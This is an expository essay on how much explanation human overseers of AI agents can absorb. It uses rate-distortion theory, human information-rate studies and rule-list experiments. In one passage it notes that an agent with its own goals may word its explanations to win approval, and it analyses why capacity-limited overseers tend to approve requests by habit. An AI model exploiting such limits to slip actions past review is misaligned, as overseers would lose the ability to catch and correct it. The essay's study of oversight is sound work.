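# How much explanation human overseers of AI can absorb: a rate-distortion account

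## How information theory describes an explanation given to an overseer

A human overseer of an AI system can approve, reject or correct what the system does. The overseer almost never sees the whole plan or computation behind an action, and instead gets a much shorter account, usually in prose. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded, relates the number of bits in a description to the loss from relying on it instead of the original. Applied to oversight, the theory offers a way to ask how much explanation a decision needs and what goes wrong when the account is shortened to fit the reader.

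Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, looks after a company's file server. It proposes to delete 200 of the 1,000 files in a directory and writes 300 words to explain why. An engineer reads the explanation and clicks "approve" or "reject".

Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of their textbook, describe the parts that any such case must have. The first is a source, which here produces the proposed deletion with all its consequences, one draw from the stream of things the agent might propose. An encoder turns this into a message. Here the agent is the encoder, and its 300-word explanation is the message. A decoder turns the message into an output. Here the engineer is the decoder, and the output is a verdict. The last part is a distortion function, which assigns a non-negative penalty to every pairing of source and output. Shannon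 (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, wrote these penalties as a matrix, with one entry for each pair of source and output letters. The penalties need not be equal, so approving a ruinous deletion can carry a much larger penalty than blocking a harmless one.

The rate is the number of bits per decision that the message carries about its source. The distortion is the average loss from acting on the message instead of the full source, and defining it requires choosing a loss function.

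### The formulas

Write X for the source, M for the explanation, V for the correct verdict and A for the verdict the overseer gives. Entropy is the basic quantity:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The entropy of X is the average surprise in X, and also the smallest average number of bits that can record X without loss. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, the entropy is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p), which falls to zero as p nears 0 or 1. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) points out that a symbol's information content depends on how rare the symbol is, regardless of how anyone interprets it. A rare typing error and an equally rare catastrophe therefore have the same number of bits, and only the distortion function can distinguish between them.

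Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another:

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X|M)

The second term is the uncertainty about X that remains after the overseer reads M. If the explanation is unrelated to the action, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. The mutual information reaches H(X) when the explanation leaves no uncertainty about the action.

The rate-distortion function combines the two ideas:

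R(D) = min I(X; A), over all rules p(a|x) with average distortion at most D

Some rules for turning cases into verdicts, including partly random rules, lose no more than D on average. The lowest possible rate, R(D), is how much the verdict depends on the case under whichever of these rules makes that dependence smallest. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the operational meaning of R(D), which is that codes meeting the limit D exist at any rate above R(D), and no code, however complex, meets it at a lower rate.

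One can also invert the rate-distortion function. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) defines the distortion-rate function D(R), the smallest loss possible with a budget of R bits, and surveys work that treats a human decision-maker as a channel with a maximum number of bits. This form suits oversight better because the reader's capacity, the most information he or she can pass on per decision or per second, is the hard constraint, and the loss has to adjust to it.

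The theory also helps determine what a short explanation should omit. Suppose the engineer wants estimates of several independent quantities, such as the disk space freed, the minutes of downtime and the cost, each with a bell-curve distribution and a squared-error loss. Cover and Thomas show that each bit used to describe one of these quantities cuts its expected squared error to a quarter. The best allocation sets a threshold and assigns bits only to the quantities whose variance exceeds it. A good short explanation therefore leaves out the quantities that vary little, rather than describing everything a little more vaguely.

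No later step can put back what an earlier one dropped. This is the data-processing inequality, which *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) states for any summary made from a signal alone:

I(V; M) ≤ I(V; X)

If the agent writes M from the record X alone, M cannot contain more information about the correct verdict than X does.

A summary can, however, keep the part that matters and discard the rest. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, took up a weakness of rate-distortion theory: somebody must choose the distortion function first, and that choice already decides which features of the source count. Their example was speech. A transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and loses none of the words; for identifying the speaker it would be a poor summary. They proposed to name a second variable, the thing one wants to know,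 and let it define relevance. With the correct verdict in that role, the task is to minimise

I(M; X) − β I(M; V)

The first term penalizes detail, and the second rewards detail that bears on the verdict. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 the best explanation is the same for every action, and as β grows the explanation becomes arbitrarily detailed. Two actions that are equally likely to be dangerous can share one summary without losing information about the verdict, however different they are in other ways.

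The last formula comes from the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which treats learning as compression. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest version, the two-part code. In this formula only, H stands for a hypothesis and D for the data:

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis. L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data given the hypothesis, which means listing the hypothesis's errors. The best hypothesis minimizes L(H) + L(D|H). In the file server example, an unexplained list of which 200 of the 1,000 files will be removed takes about 720 bits. The rule "everything in the temp folder, with three exceptions" might take 60 bits, and naming the exceptions takes 27 more. The rule is a good explanation because it reduces the total from 720 bits to under 90.

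Grünwald warns that L(H) can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so a description length means little without the code that produced it. The sum also has no term for loss, so the 27 bits would not change even if one of the three exceptions held the only copy of the payroll records.

### One dangerous action in a hundred

If 1 proposed action in 100 is dangerous and the correct verdict is to reject exactly those, the source reduces to a single yes-or-no variable with p = 0.01 and entropy H(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits. The entropy is low because the correct verdict is nearly always "approve". Across 1,000 actions the total is about 81 bits, roughly the number needed to specify which ten are dangerous.

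For a source of this kind, with every wrong verdict costing 1 and every right one costing 0, Krishnamachari derives a closed formula:

R(D) = H(p) − H(D), for D up to the smaller of p and 1 − p

However the message is encoded, the overseer's remaining uncertainty about the truth equals the uncertainty about whether the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is wrong with probability D, that uncertainty is at most H(D) bits. The message must supply the difference between the overseer's initial uncertainty and H(D). Halving the error rate to 0.5% therefore requires 0.081 − 0.045, or about 0.035 bits per decision. Removing the remaining errors requires more, 0.045 bits, because the curve steepens as errors become rare.

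A 300-word explanation in English is about 1,700 characters long. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimated the entropy of long-form prose, stripped of punctuation, at 0.77 bits per character for human authors and 0.74 for OpenAI's GPT-5. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model's predictions and got a value consistent with Shannon's old estimate of about 1 bit per character. At these rates, the explanation has an entropy of between about 1,250 and 1,700 bits, at least 15,000 times that of the verdict it should support.

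The engineer needs only a fraction of a bit about the verdict, but nobody has marked which parts of the explanation contain it. The verdict may depend on a folder name in the ninth sentence that is harmless alone but alarming beside a date in the second. The engineer therefore has to take in a good part of the 1,700 characters and combine them with what he or she knows about the server. The agent could instead send only the word "safe" or "dangerous", and over a long run those words would compress to 0.081 bits each, but then the agent would have made the decision. Most of what an explanation contains beyond the verdict is there so that somebody else can check the verdict.

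An engineer who approves everything needs no explanation. This strategy is at the far end of the curve. It uses zero bits and errs on 1% of decisions, so R(0.01) = 0, and an employer who graded overseers by accuracy would give the engineer 99%. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, found the same behaviour in a toy model. A decision-maker with limited capacity faced two equally likely tasks. Each task had an action worth 1 in that task and 0 in the other, and a third action was worth 0.7 in both. With ample capacity, the decision-maker always chose the right specialist action. With little capacity, it took the 0.7 action regardless of the task, which was optimal given its limits. Blanket approval can be a sensible response to limited capacity as well as a symptom of laziness.

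Whether approving every action is sensible depends on the loss assigned to each kind of error. Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous, a missed danger has a loss of 100, and a false alarm has a loss of 1. Approving everything then has an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1.00 per decision, while rejecting everything has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. An engineer with no information about individual actions should therefore reject them all, although the difference is small.

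The same change of loss also changes how useful a given number of bits is. The code that was best for plain accuracy at 0.035 bits lets about half of the dangerous actions through and rarely blocks a safe one. Under the new loss, it loses about 0.50 per decision. Another code flags 9% of actions, including all the dangerous ones. Its rate is H(0.01) − 0.09 × H(1/9), also about 0.035 bits. Its error rate is 8%, much worse than approving everything, but its weighted loss is 0.08 per decision.

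| Strategy | Bits per decision | Error rate | Loss if a missed danger costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 1% | 1.00 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Best code for accuracy | 0.035 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| Flag nine in a hundred, missing none | 0.035 | 8% | 0.08 |

Two explanations that carry the same amount of information can differ sixfold in harm. An agent that has learned to write for accuracy would use its words for that rather than to reduce harm.

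### Length, absorption and decisions

People who call an explanation "informative" may mean any of three quantities. Description length is the number of bits needed to write the explanation in a fixed code, whether or not anyone reads it. Absorbed information is the part the reader takes in, which an experimenter can estimate by testing what the reader can now predict or answer. Decision information is I(A; V), the mutual information between the overseer's verdict and the correct one.

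For a reader who relies on the message alone, the first of these caps the other two, because mutual information cannot exceed entropy, and entropy cannot exceed average code length. These inequalities are general, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to bound how far a trained neural network depends on its training data. Decision information also has a lower ceiling, which in the example is 0.081 bits per decision, however long the explanation grows.

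The actual amounts can fall far below those ceilings. An engineer might read every word, know the 200 files well enough to pass an exam on them, and still approve every request. Description length and absorbed information are then high, but decision information is zero. A colleague who skims, catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones is wrong about five times as often. Yet the colleague's verdicts carry about 0.033 bits each, roughly two-fifths of the information needed to be certain whether an action is dangerous, and the weighted loss is 0.15, compared with 1.00 for the first engineer.

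Decision information has its own faults. It ignores the consequences of errors, and an overseer whose verdicts were always wrong would score the full 0.081 bits, because reversing them would give the truth. It is good at revealing a shortage of information, from which Fano's inequality can give a minimum error rate.

### What the reader already knows

So far the engineer has known only the base rate. Real overseers know more, and that knowledge lowers the rate that the explanation must supply. In the formulas, H(V|S) replaces H(V), where H(V|S) is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains given the overseer's prior knowledge S.

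Suppose every dangerous action touches the production database, one action in ten does so, and the engineer can see at a glance which ones. The other nine in ten then need no explanation. Among the actions that touch the database, the chance of danger is 10%, and H(0.1) is 0.469 bits, so the average uncertainty over all decisions drops from 0.081 bits to 0.047. The rate needed for a 0.5% error rate drops from 0.035 bits to about 0.018, provided the agent also knows what the engineer can see and uses that to decide what to explain.

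Shared knowledge shortens the wording as well. Yang and colleagues describe the two-part code as a message in which Alice sends Bob the labels of a data set. She doesn't send the inputs because Bob already has them. In another scheme, Bob also has the training procedure, so he can rebuild the trained network from the labels and Alice doesn't need to send any parameters. Similarly, in an office, "Same clean-up as last Tuesday" is a complete explanation for someone who remembers last Tuesday, but a new colleague would learn almost nothing from it.

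Prior beliefs can also be wrong, and then an explanation has to carry more information. If 1 action in 100 is dangerous, an engineer who believes the rate is 1 in 10,000 needs evidence about a hundred times as strong to become as alarmed as one who knows the true rate.

Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018), in *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, included the human's own knowledge in a formal model. They made an early argument that a machine must communicate at a rate suited to people, writing that computers exchange billions of bits per second and humans hundreds. They therefore argued for studying the human and machine as a team rather than the machine's accuracy alone. In their model, the machine observes some evidence, calculates how strongly it favours one class over the other, and reports that strength to the human on a coarse scale with k levels. The human combines this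 report with a separate private observation and decides. A two-level scale represents a black box that announces only its classification, and a scale with more levels represents an interpretable model.

They proved that the finer scale gives the team a lower probability of error. The proof uses Chernoff information, the exponent that sets how fast the best achievable error rate falls as evidence accumulates. Splitting one level of the scale into several raises this exponent. The result holds even if the human's private observation is very noisy, but it requires that observation to be independent of the machine's evidence once the true class is fixed. This assumption will often fail when an engineer and an agent look at the same server.

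The model also defines explanation so broadly that, as Varshney and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot distinguish an interpretable classifier from a black box that reports a confidence score. They also acknowledge that the model does not describe people when the number of levels is very large, because people can process only so much, and they exclude that case by assumption. Within the model, more detail always helps because reading takes no effort. The theorem supports a finer message, but it cannot be used to find the point at which the detail becomes too much.

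### Where the theory fits badly

Rate-distortion theory describes long runs of decisions. For a single action, the agent can either send the same message in every case, which conveys no information, or choose between at least two messages, which takes a full bit. A rate of 0.035 bits is possible only as an average over many actions described together. Krishnamachari illustrates the inefficiency of short codes by using one bit to describe two flips of a fair coin. The best code has an error rate of 25% at half a bit per flip, although the theoretical minimum for that error rate is 0.189 bits per flip. The excess shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of symbols. An engineer who reviews a thousand actions overnight could come close to the theoretical minimum with a list of suspect actions, but one who must answer before the agent can take its next step cannot.

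A second difficulty is that Cover and Thomas define the distortion of a sequence as the mean over its items, and they note that their theory does not apply directly to the largest single error. For some AI systems, that error is all that matters. Weighting missed dangers heavily, as in the example, helps, but enough days with little error can still offset a disaster in the average.

The theorem also assumes that the source's probabilities are known and that each case is an independent draw from them. The information bottleneck also requires the joint distribution of the signal and the thing of interest, which Tishby and colleagues assume is available, setting aside the problem of estimating it from samples. In oversight, that distribution would be a table showing how likely each sort of action is to be dangerous. Nobody has such a table for a new AI system, and an old table goes out of date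 when the developer releases the next version. The figure of 1 in 100 above is stipulated, but a real overseer has to estimate it, partly from the explanations whose worth is in question.

The formalism also assumes that the encoder cooperates. *Shannon information and integrated information* describes the ideal arrangement as one where an external observer designs the encoding and decoding together. The agent and the engineer have no such designer, and an agent with its own goals may choose its words to win approval. Even an honest agent can't compress its account to what matters for the verdict unless it already knows what matters, and people appoint an overseer mostly because they doubt that the agent knows this.

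The most serious problem with using information theory to measure how much explanation a person can absorb is that it leaves out the effort of decoding. Mutual information is defined as if the reader could carry out any computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the problem with encryption. An intercepted message may contain everything about the original, but an eavesdropper without the key or unlimited computing power learns nothing from it. The paper replaces mutual information with a quantity that counts only what a reader can extract using a specified family of prediction methods. This quantity equals mutual information when the family is unrestricted. Under a restriction, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, because computation, such as decrypting the message, can create usable information.

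By Shannon's measure, a summary of a 40,000-line log can lose information about whether the deletion is safe but cannot add any. For an engineer with five minutes, though, the summary can add a great deal of usable information, because the summariser has done work that the engineer had no time to do. This gain is the best formal reason for writing explanations at all. Its size depends on what the engineer can extract from a page of text, which no formula can tell us. Researchers can estimate the gain directly for a neural network by specifying the family of methods it can use to extract information, but for a human reader they have to run experiments.

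## Laboratory measurements of how much information people use in a choice

Psychologists began to measure people as communication channels within a few years of Shannon's first paper on information theory. An experimenter presents a stimulus drawn at random from a known set, the person responds, and the mutual information between stimulus and response measures how much information the person transmitted. As the set grows, this amount rises and then levels off at the person's capacity for that task.

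Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, collected the early results. In one experiment, listeners heard tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and identified each by a number. They never confused two or three tones, but made many mistakes with fourteen. The information transmitted levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to sorting tones into six classes without error. Loudness gave 2.3 bits, the saltiness of water 1.9, and the position of a pointer between two marks 3.25. The mean across all the simple stimuli in Miller's survey was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories. People with absolute pitch were an exception. They can identify 50 or 60 tones, and Miller admitted he couldn't explain how.

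These capacities are measured in bits per judgement, regardless of how long the judgement takes. Extending a very brief exposure to five seconds raised capacity only a little, from 2.6 to 2.7 bits for the area of a shape and from 2.8 to 3.3 bits for the slant of a line. These limits matter for the model by Varshney and colleagues, in which a finer scale always helps. If a screen showed the strength of the machine's evidence as a shade of red, Miller's figures suggest that most people would stop benefiting after about half a dozen shades. A printed percentage would avoid the difficulty of recognising the level, but the overseer would still have to know what to do about 73% as opposed to 78%.

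People can convey more information about stimuli that vary in several ways. One experiment used sounds with six properties, each of which could take five values, making 15,625 possible sounds, or 13.9 bits. Listeners who rated all six properties transmitted 7.2 bits. This total was higher than for any single property, but each judgement was less precise.

Immediate memory, by contrast, is limited mainly by the number of items, which Miller called "chunks", rather than the number of bits. People could repeat about nine binary digits, worth one bit each, or about five short words from a list of a thousand, worth about ten bits each, so the number of bits varied more than fivefold. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, drilled himself in renaming groups of binary digits as single numbers and could then repeat 40 digits. Volunteers who studied the same trick for five or ten minutes gained less than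 expected, probably because they forgot the next group while still renaming the last. For an engineer who remembers last Tuesday's clean-up, "same as last Tuesday" is one chunk. An unfamiliar abbreviation may shorten the text without reducing how much the reader has to remember.

### Bits per second

In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick timed people as they pressed the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps had lit up. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman restated the result in bits a year later, and it became known as Hick's law:

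T = a + bH

T is the average reaction time, H is the entropy of the signal, a is a fixed delay and b is the time each bit takes. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate in these experiments at about 5 bits per second, so doubling the number of lamps adds about a fifth of a second. Other experimental designs gave rates from a few bits per second to ten, which suggests that the rate depends partly on the design. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied the uncertainty of the stimuli and how long people saw them. From people's accuracy, they estimated a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second for selecting and prioritising information. Hick's participants had an advantage over most overseers because they knew beforehand every possible signal and the one correct response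 to each.

Estimates for speech depend heavily on how much context the measurement includes. An analysis of recordings in 17 languages gave 39 bits per second. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used a language model to calculate how surprising each word of English conversation was given the preceding half-minute or so of talk. They obtained 4.04 bits per word, or 13.2 bits per second. Context lowers the estimate because it makes even a rare word like "protein" easy to predict at the end of a sentence about eating more fish. A listener who predicts better than the model receives fewer bits, and one whose attention wanders may receive more. Bergey and DeDeo stress that 13 bits per second is an average, not a limit on speech.

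The reading figure is the weakest of these. Zheng and Meister note that the eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters each time. At one bit per letter, that is 28 to 45 bits per second. But they also write that speed readers who reach 700 words per minute triple their rate, which puts ordinary reading at about 233 words per minute, or 19 bits per second. Neither calculation uses a response from the reader. Both give the description length of the text that passes before the eyes, and readers could absorb far less.

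Zheng and Meister's own estimate for human behaviour in general is about 10 bits per second. Their method starts from a task, because a task determines which differences between actions count. Hitting a different key changes a typist's text, and hitting the same key harder does not. The information rate is then

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where A is what the person does in the next second and C is the context, including the task. If the person makes no errors, the context fixes the action and the second term is zero. An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second, and at one bit per character this gives 10 bits per second.

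Slow fingers might explain that number, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a record-holder studied one for 5.5 seconds, so he took in 11.8 bits per second. Memory champions took in 4.9 bits per second with binary digits and 17.7 with a shuffled pack of cards. Zheng and Meister consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two.

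Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, which would raise the rate enormously. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include judging a proposed deletion. Jiang (2026) raises a different doubt in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. The method counts only distinctions that show up in behaviour, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist without affecting the figure. Nobody has measured whether one exists.

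A more practical problem is that many of the people measured for the figure are experts or champions. The 168,000 volunteers in the typing data averaged 51 words per minute, according to The New York Times. By the same arithmetic, that is about 4 bits per second.

### Which information people give up

A capacity figure doesn't determine which information a person will use when there is too much. Samuel Gershman, Lucy Lai and others developed a theory of this, called policy compression, from rate-distortion theory. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its complexity is the mutual information between situations and actions, I(S; A). Approving every request is a policy of zero complexity. The reward-complexity curve shows the highest average reward a policy can earn at each level of complexity. It is the distortion-rate function with reward in place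 of loss.

Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, give the form of the best policy at every point on the curve:

π*(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a) + log P*(a))

Q(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in situation s. P*(a) is how often the person takes action a across all situations, and β grows as the policy becomes more complex. When β is large, the person chooses the action with the highest expected reward in that situation. As β shrinks, the second term begins to dominate, so under this formula a person with little capacity does best by relying on habit and taking the actions he or she usually takes.

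Suppose the engineer's policy approves 99 requests in 100, and rejecting the current one would be better by Δ. The odds of rejection are then exp(βΔ)/99. For rejection to be as likely as approval, βΔ has to reach about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99. If the policy rejected half of all requests, any positive Δ would make rejection more likely than approval. An engineer with a strong habit of approving can therefore notice something wrong with a request and still be more likely to approve it.

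In an early test of the theory, 91 people learned by trial and error which one action was rewarded for each picture. Each person completed 14 blocks, half with three pictures and half with six, and saw each picture 12 to 14 times in a block. The researchers measured the complexity of each person's policy by estimating the mutual information between pictures and actions, then used the curve to find the highest reward possible at that complexity. This reward had a correlation of 0.91 with what people earned. People used more complex policies in the blocks with six pictures than in those with three, but still earned less.

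That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because pressing more of the right keys raises both the reward and the mutual information. The evidence about habit is stronger. A model with an adjustable weight on the habit term can fit any tendency to repeat actions, but the theory requires the weight to be exactly 1. The estimated weight fell between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of participants, and for 96% of 1,000 people who played an online game with 32 different situations. However, people with the simplest policies earned less than the theory predicts for policies that simple. They may also have lacked the resources to find the best simple policy, or followed some less demanding rule of thumb.

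Liu and colleagues added the cost of time. In their first experiment, 97 people saw one of four images on each trial and pressed one of four keys. The right key paid off with probability 0.75 and each wrong key with probability 0.25. The blocks lasted about three minutes each and differed in the pause after each trial, which was 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds. Liu and colleagues assumed that people read out their internal code for a situation at a constant speed, as in Hick's law, so that a more complex policy takes longer to carry out. The quantity to maximise is then

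reward per trial / (response time + pause)

Pressing keys without looking at the image earns 0.375 per trial, and always pressing the right key earns 0.75. Suppose a blind press takes 0.3 seconds and a correct one 0.9. Ignoring the time for feedback, the blind strategy earns 1.25 per second and the careful one 0.83 when there is no pause between trials. With a two-second pause, the blind strategy earns 0.16 per second and the careful one 0.26. Consistent with this arithmetic, people's policies became more complex as the pause grew. The experiment did not involve approving an agent's actions, but the same arithmetic applies to an engineer whose employer counts cleared requests. If each request appears as soon as the last one is cleared, reading carefully lowers the engineer's count.

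### A fixed ceiling or a price

Participants used less complex policies than the formula recommended even after it allowed for time, as though using information had a further cost. Psychologists and economists disagree about how to describe such a shortfall. One view is that people have a fixed capacity and earn as much as they can within it. The other is that using information has a cost, so people pay attention only until another bit would be worth less than it costs. This second view is the usual form of rational inattention, an approach in economics that Christopher Sims founded.

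The two views differ about what happens when the stakes rise. Multiply every reward by k. Under a fixed ceiling the best policy stays the same, because the same actions are still the best that the available bits allow. Under a constant price θ per bit, a person adds complexity I until

k V′(I) = θ

where V′(I) is the extra reward that a little more complexity would bring. A larger k therefore means more information used. If the price itself rises with use, the right-hand side becomes θ₁ + 2θ₂I. Higher stakes still increase the information used, but less and less.

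Liu and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment, with 119 people. The right key usually paid 2.5 cents in one block and 0.025 cents in the other, while a wrong key always paid 0.024 cents. Every trial lasted 1.5 seconds however quickly the person answered, so people gained nothing by rushing. Their policies were more complex when the reward was high, contrary to what a simple ceiling on complexity would predict. Across all four experiments, a model whose penalty rose faster than complexity fitted better than one with a constant penalty per bit, and both fitted much better than a model with no penalty.

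On average, the right key was worth about 2 cents more than a wrong one in the high-reward block and less than a thousandth of a cent more in the low-reward block. The experiment therefore compared a small reward with almost none, and an overseer who already takes the job seriously may not read any more carefully when the stakes double. The results were also a problem for the price view, because a person who cared only about money should have ignored the images in the low-reward block, and participants did not. To fit the models, Liu and colleagues assumed after the fact that people also valued being right, at 75% of the high reward.

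They accept that a ceiling exists, since a brain has finitely many neurons, but argue that if using more information took steeply more effort, people would stop well short of the ceiling and so hide where it is. In another of their experiments, policy complexity was still increasing when the number of images went from six to seven. Whether overseers are limited by a ceiling or by rising effort affects what an employer should change. Shorter explanations or more time would help in either case, but greater rewards for catching a dangerous action would help only if the limit is effort, and then only up to a point.

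### A budget for thirty seconds

Suppose the engineer has 30 seconds to review each request. Multiplying the rates by 30 gives a rough budget.

| Measurement | Bits per second | Bits in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive control (Wu and colleagues) | 3–4 | 90–120 |
| Matching keys to lamps (Hick) | 5 | 150 |
| Expert typing (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 300 |
| Conversation (Bergey and DeDeo) | 13 | 400 |
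| Reading at 233 words per minute | 19 | 580 |
| Reading, from eye movements | 28–45 | 840–1,350 |

The reading rows measure how much text a person sees, so the rows above them are better guides to how much a person can use. For someone between an average and an expert performer, 100 to 300 bits seems reasonable. That is more than a thousand times the 0.081 bits that the verdict requires, but no more than about a quarter of the 1,250 to 1,700 bits in the agent's 300-word explanation. At 233 words per minute, the engineer would run out of time before reading half of that explanation. The unexplained list of 200 files, at 720 bits, is also more than the engineer could use, but the rule with three exceptions is within the limit at under 90 bits.

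The budget is optimistic because each situation in the key-pressing experiments had a correct response that people knew or could learn by repetition. Liu and colleagues attribute the mental effort they measured to memorising those pairings. An engineer reading an argument for a new deletion has no such pairing to recall, so he or she has to work out what the situation is and may never find out whether the verdict was right.

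Shannon's measure can also assign few bits to the sentences that most need checking. Bergey and DeDeo give the example of a teacher telling a student about a failing exam grade. After "you did so badly on this exam that your grade is", the letter F is very probable, so it carries little information. Many teachers will still hesitate before saying it, to make sure it is right. Similarly, after three reassuring sentences about temporary files, "so the folder is safe to delete" is almost predictable. The engineer can read it in two seconds but might need ten minutes on the server to check it.

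The budget may be too pessimistic in another respect, because a few words can convey a great deal to a reader who shares the writer's background, as Jiang also points out. There is no known way to convert either effect into the bits in the table, so the budget can show that an explanation is too long to take in, but not that a shorter one is enough to judge by.

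## Rule lists and price models: early experiments on explanation length

From 2018, researchers in interpretable machine learning tested how people use explanations more directly than experiments on naming tones or pressing keys could. They gave volunteers explanations of different sizes and measured what the volunteers could do with them. The models were tiny by today's standards, just a few lines of rules or a formula for the price of a flat, so a complete and accurate explanation fitted on one screen. That is rarely possible for a language model.

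### Checking a meal against an alien's rules

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked people to check the recommendations of an imaginary system that had studied a group of aliens. On each trial, a volunteer saw facts about one alien, a recommended meal, and rules that supposedly described the alien's tastes, then judged whether the meal agreed with the rules. In a second version, the facts were symptoms and the recommendations were drugs. The experiments used aliens so that people couldn't rely on their own knowledge of food or medicine, and every question introduced a new alien so that nobody could carry a rule over from the last one.

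The rules formed a decision set, a list of if-then statements in which the reader looks for the one that applies. Here is a small set adapted from the recipe version:

- coughing or checking the news → windy
- weekend and windy → fruit and grains
- snowing and windy → vegetables or spices

Suppose the alien is coughing, it is the weekend, and the system recommends an apple and rice. Coughing implies "windy", and "weekend and windy" implies fruit and grains. A dictionary on the screen confirms that rice is a grain, so the answer is yes. The same rules also fit on two longer lines, without the invented concept:

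- weekend and (coughing or checking the news) → fruit and grains
- snowing and (coughing or checking the news) → vegetables or spices

Narayanan and colleagues varied the number of lines from two to ten and the number of terms in each rule's output from two to five. In separate experiments they varied how many new concepts like "windy" the rules contained, whether those concepts had names, and how often the same condition came up. They recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of the 452 who passed the practice questions. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), largely the same team, then recruited 900 people for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, of whom 367 passed. They kept the checking task and added two more. In one, people chose a meal that the rules allowed, and in the other they worked out whether changing one fact would change the answer.

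The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, with the recipe version first and the medical version second.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more output term | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
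| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |

New concepts slowed participants much more than repetition did, and in the second study the effect of repetition was not statistically significant. This result raised doubts about the effort that designers of rule-based models had put into keeping rules from overlapping. The effect of adding lines is less certain. Going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in the first study but only 8 or 9 in the second, although the team and the screens were nearly the same. The effect in the second study was also significant in only one of the two versions, and the paper's text and table differ on which one.

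Accuracy hardly changed. In the first study, it fell slightly with more lines in the medical version, and rose slightly with more new concepts, perhaps because harder rules made people concentrate. In the second study, no change to the rules significantly affected accuracy. The type of question mattered more, since people made more mistakes when they had to reason about a changed fact.

Ratings of difficulty mostly rose with response time. Lage and colleagues warn that their volunteers may have disliked long explanations because they earned more per hour by finishing sooner. But people without that incentive may have the same preference. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a user study in which participants compared explanations of how a computer had scheduled two meetings. They tended to prefer the explanation that cited fewer people's wishes, and the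 preference was stronger when the difference in length was greater.

Half of the recommendations in the first study were consistent with the rules, so a perfect verdict carried one bit of decision information, whether the rules took up two lines or ten. Only the line that applied affected the answer. Adding lines increased the description length but left the distortion, measured as the share of wrong answers, about the same. People took longer to check the longer explanations, as one would expect if the limit is on bits per second rather than bits per decision.

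Volunteers could take extra time over longer explanations because both teams told them to put accuracy first and speed second. In their pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that time limits made accuracy much worse, because people guessed rather than give no answer. An engineer with 30 seconds per request works in conditions closer to those of the pilot studies than to those behind the published results. The screening also removed more than half of the people in the second study, so the finding that length doesn't hurt accuracy applies to patient readers who were already good at the task.

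A line like those above has about 35 characters, or roughly 35 bits at one bit per character. At that rate, 3.5 seconds per line is 10 bits per second, and one second per line is 35. These figures are close to Zheng and Meister's for typing and for reading, but I would not rely on the match, because rules about aliens are harder to predict than English prose and people skip lines that obviously don't apply.

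### Concepts that a reader has to learn first

Both studies call a new concept like "windy" a cognitive chunk, after Miller's word for the units of immediate memory. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are hard to remember until one sees CIA, FBI and NSA. In the experiments, a chunk was a combination of conditions that could recur in several rules. People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time than when they used a name for it, although both teams had expected the name to save time.

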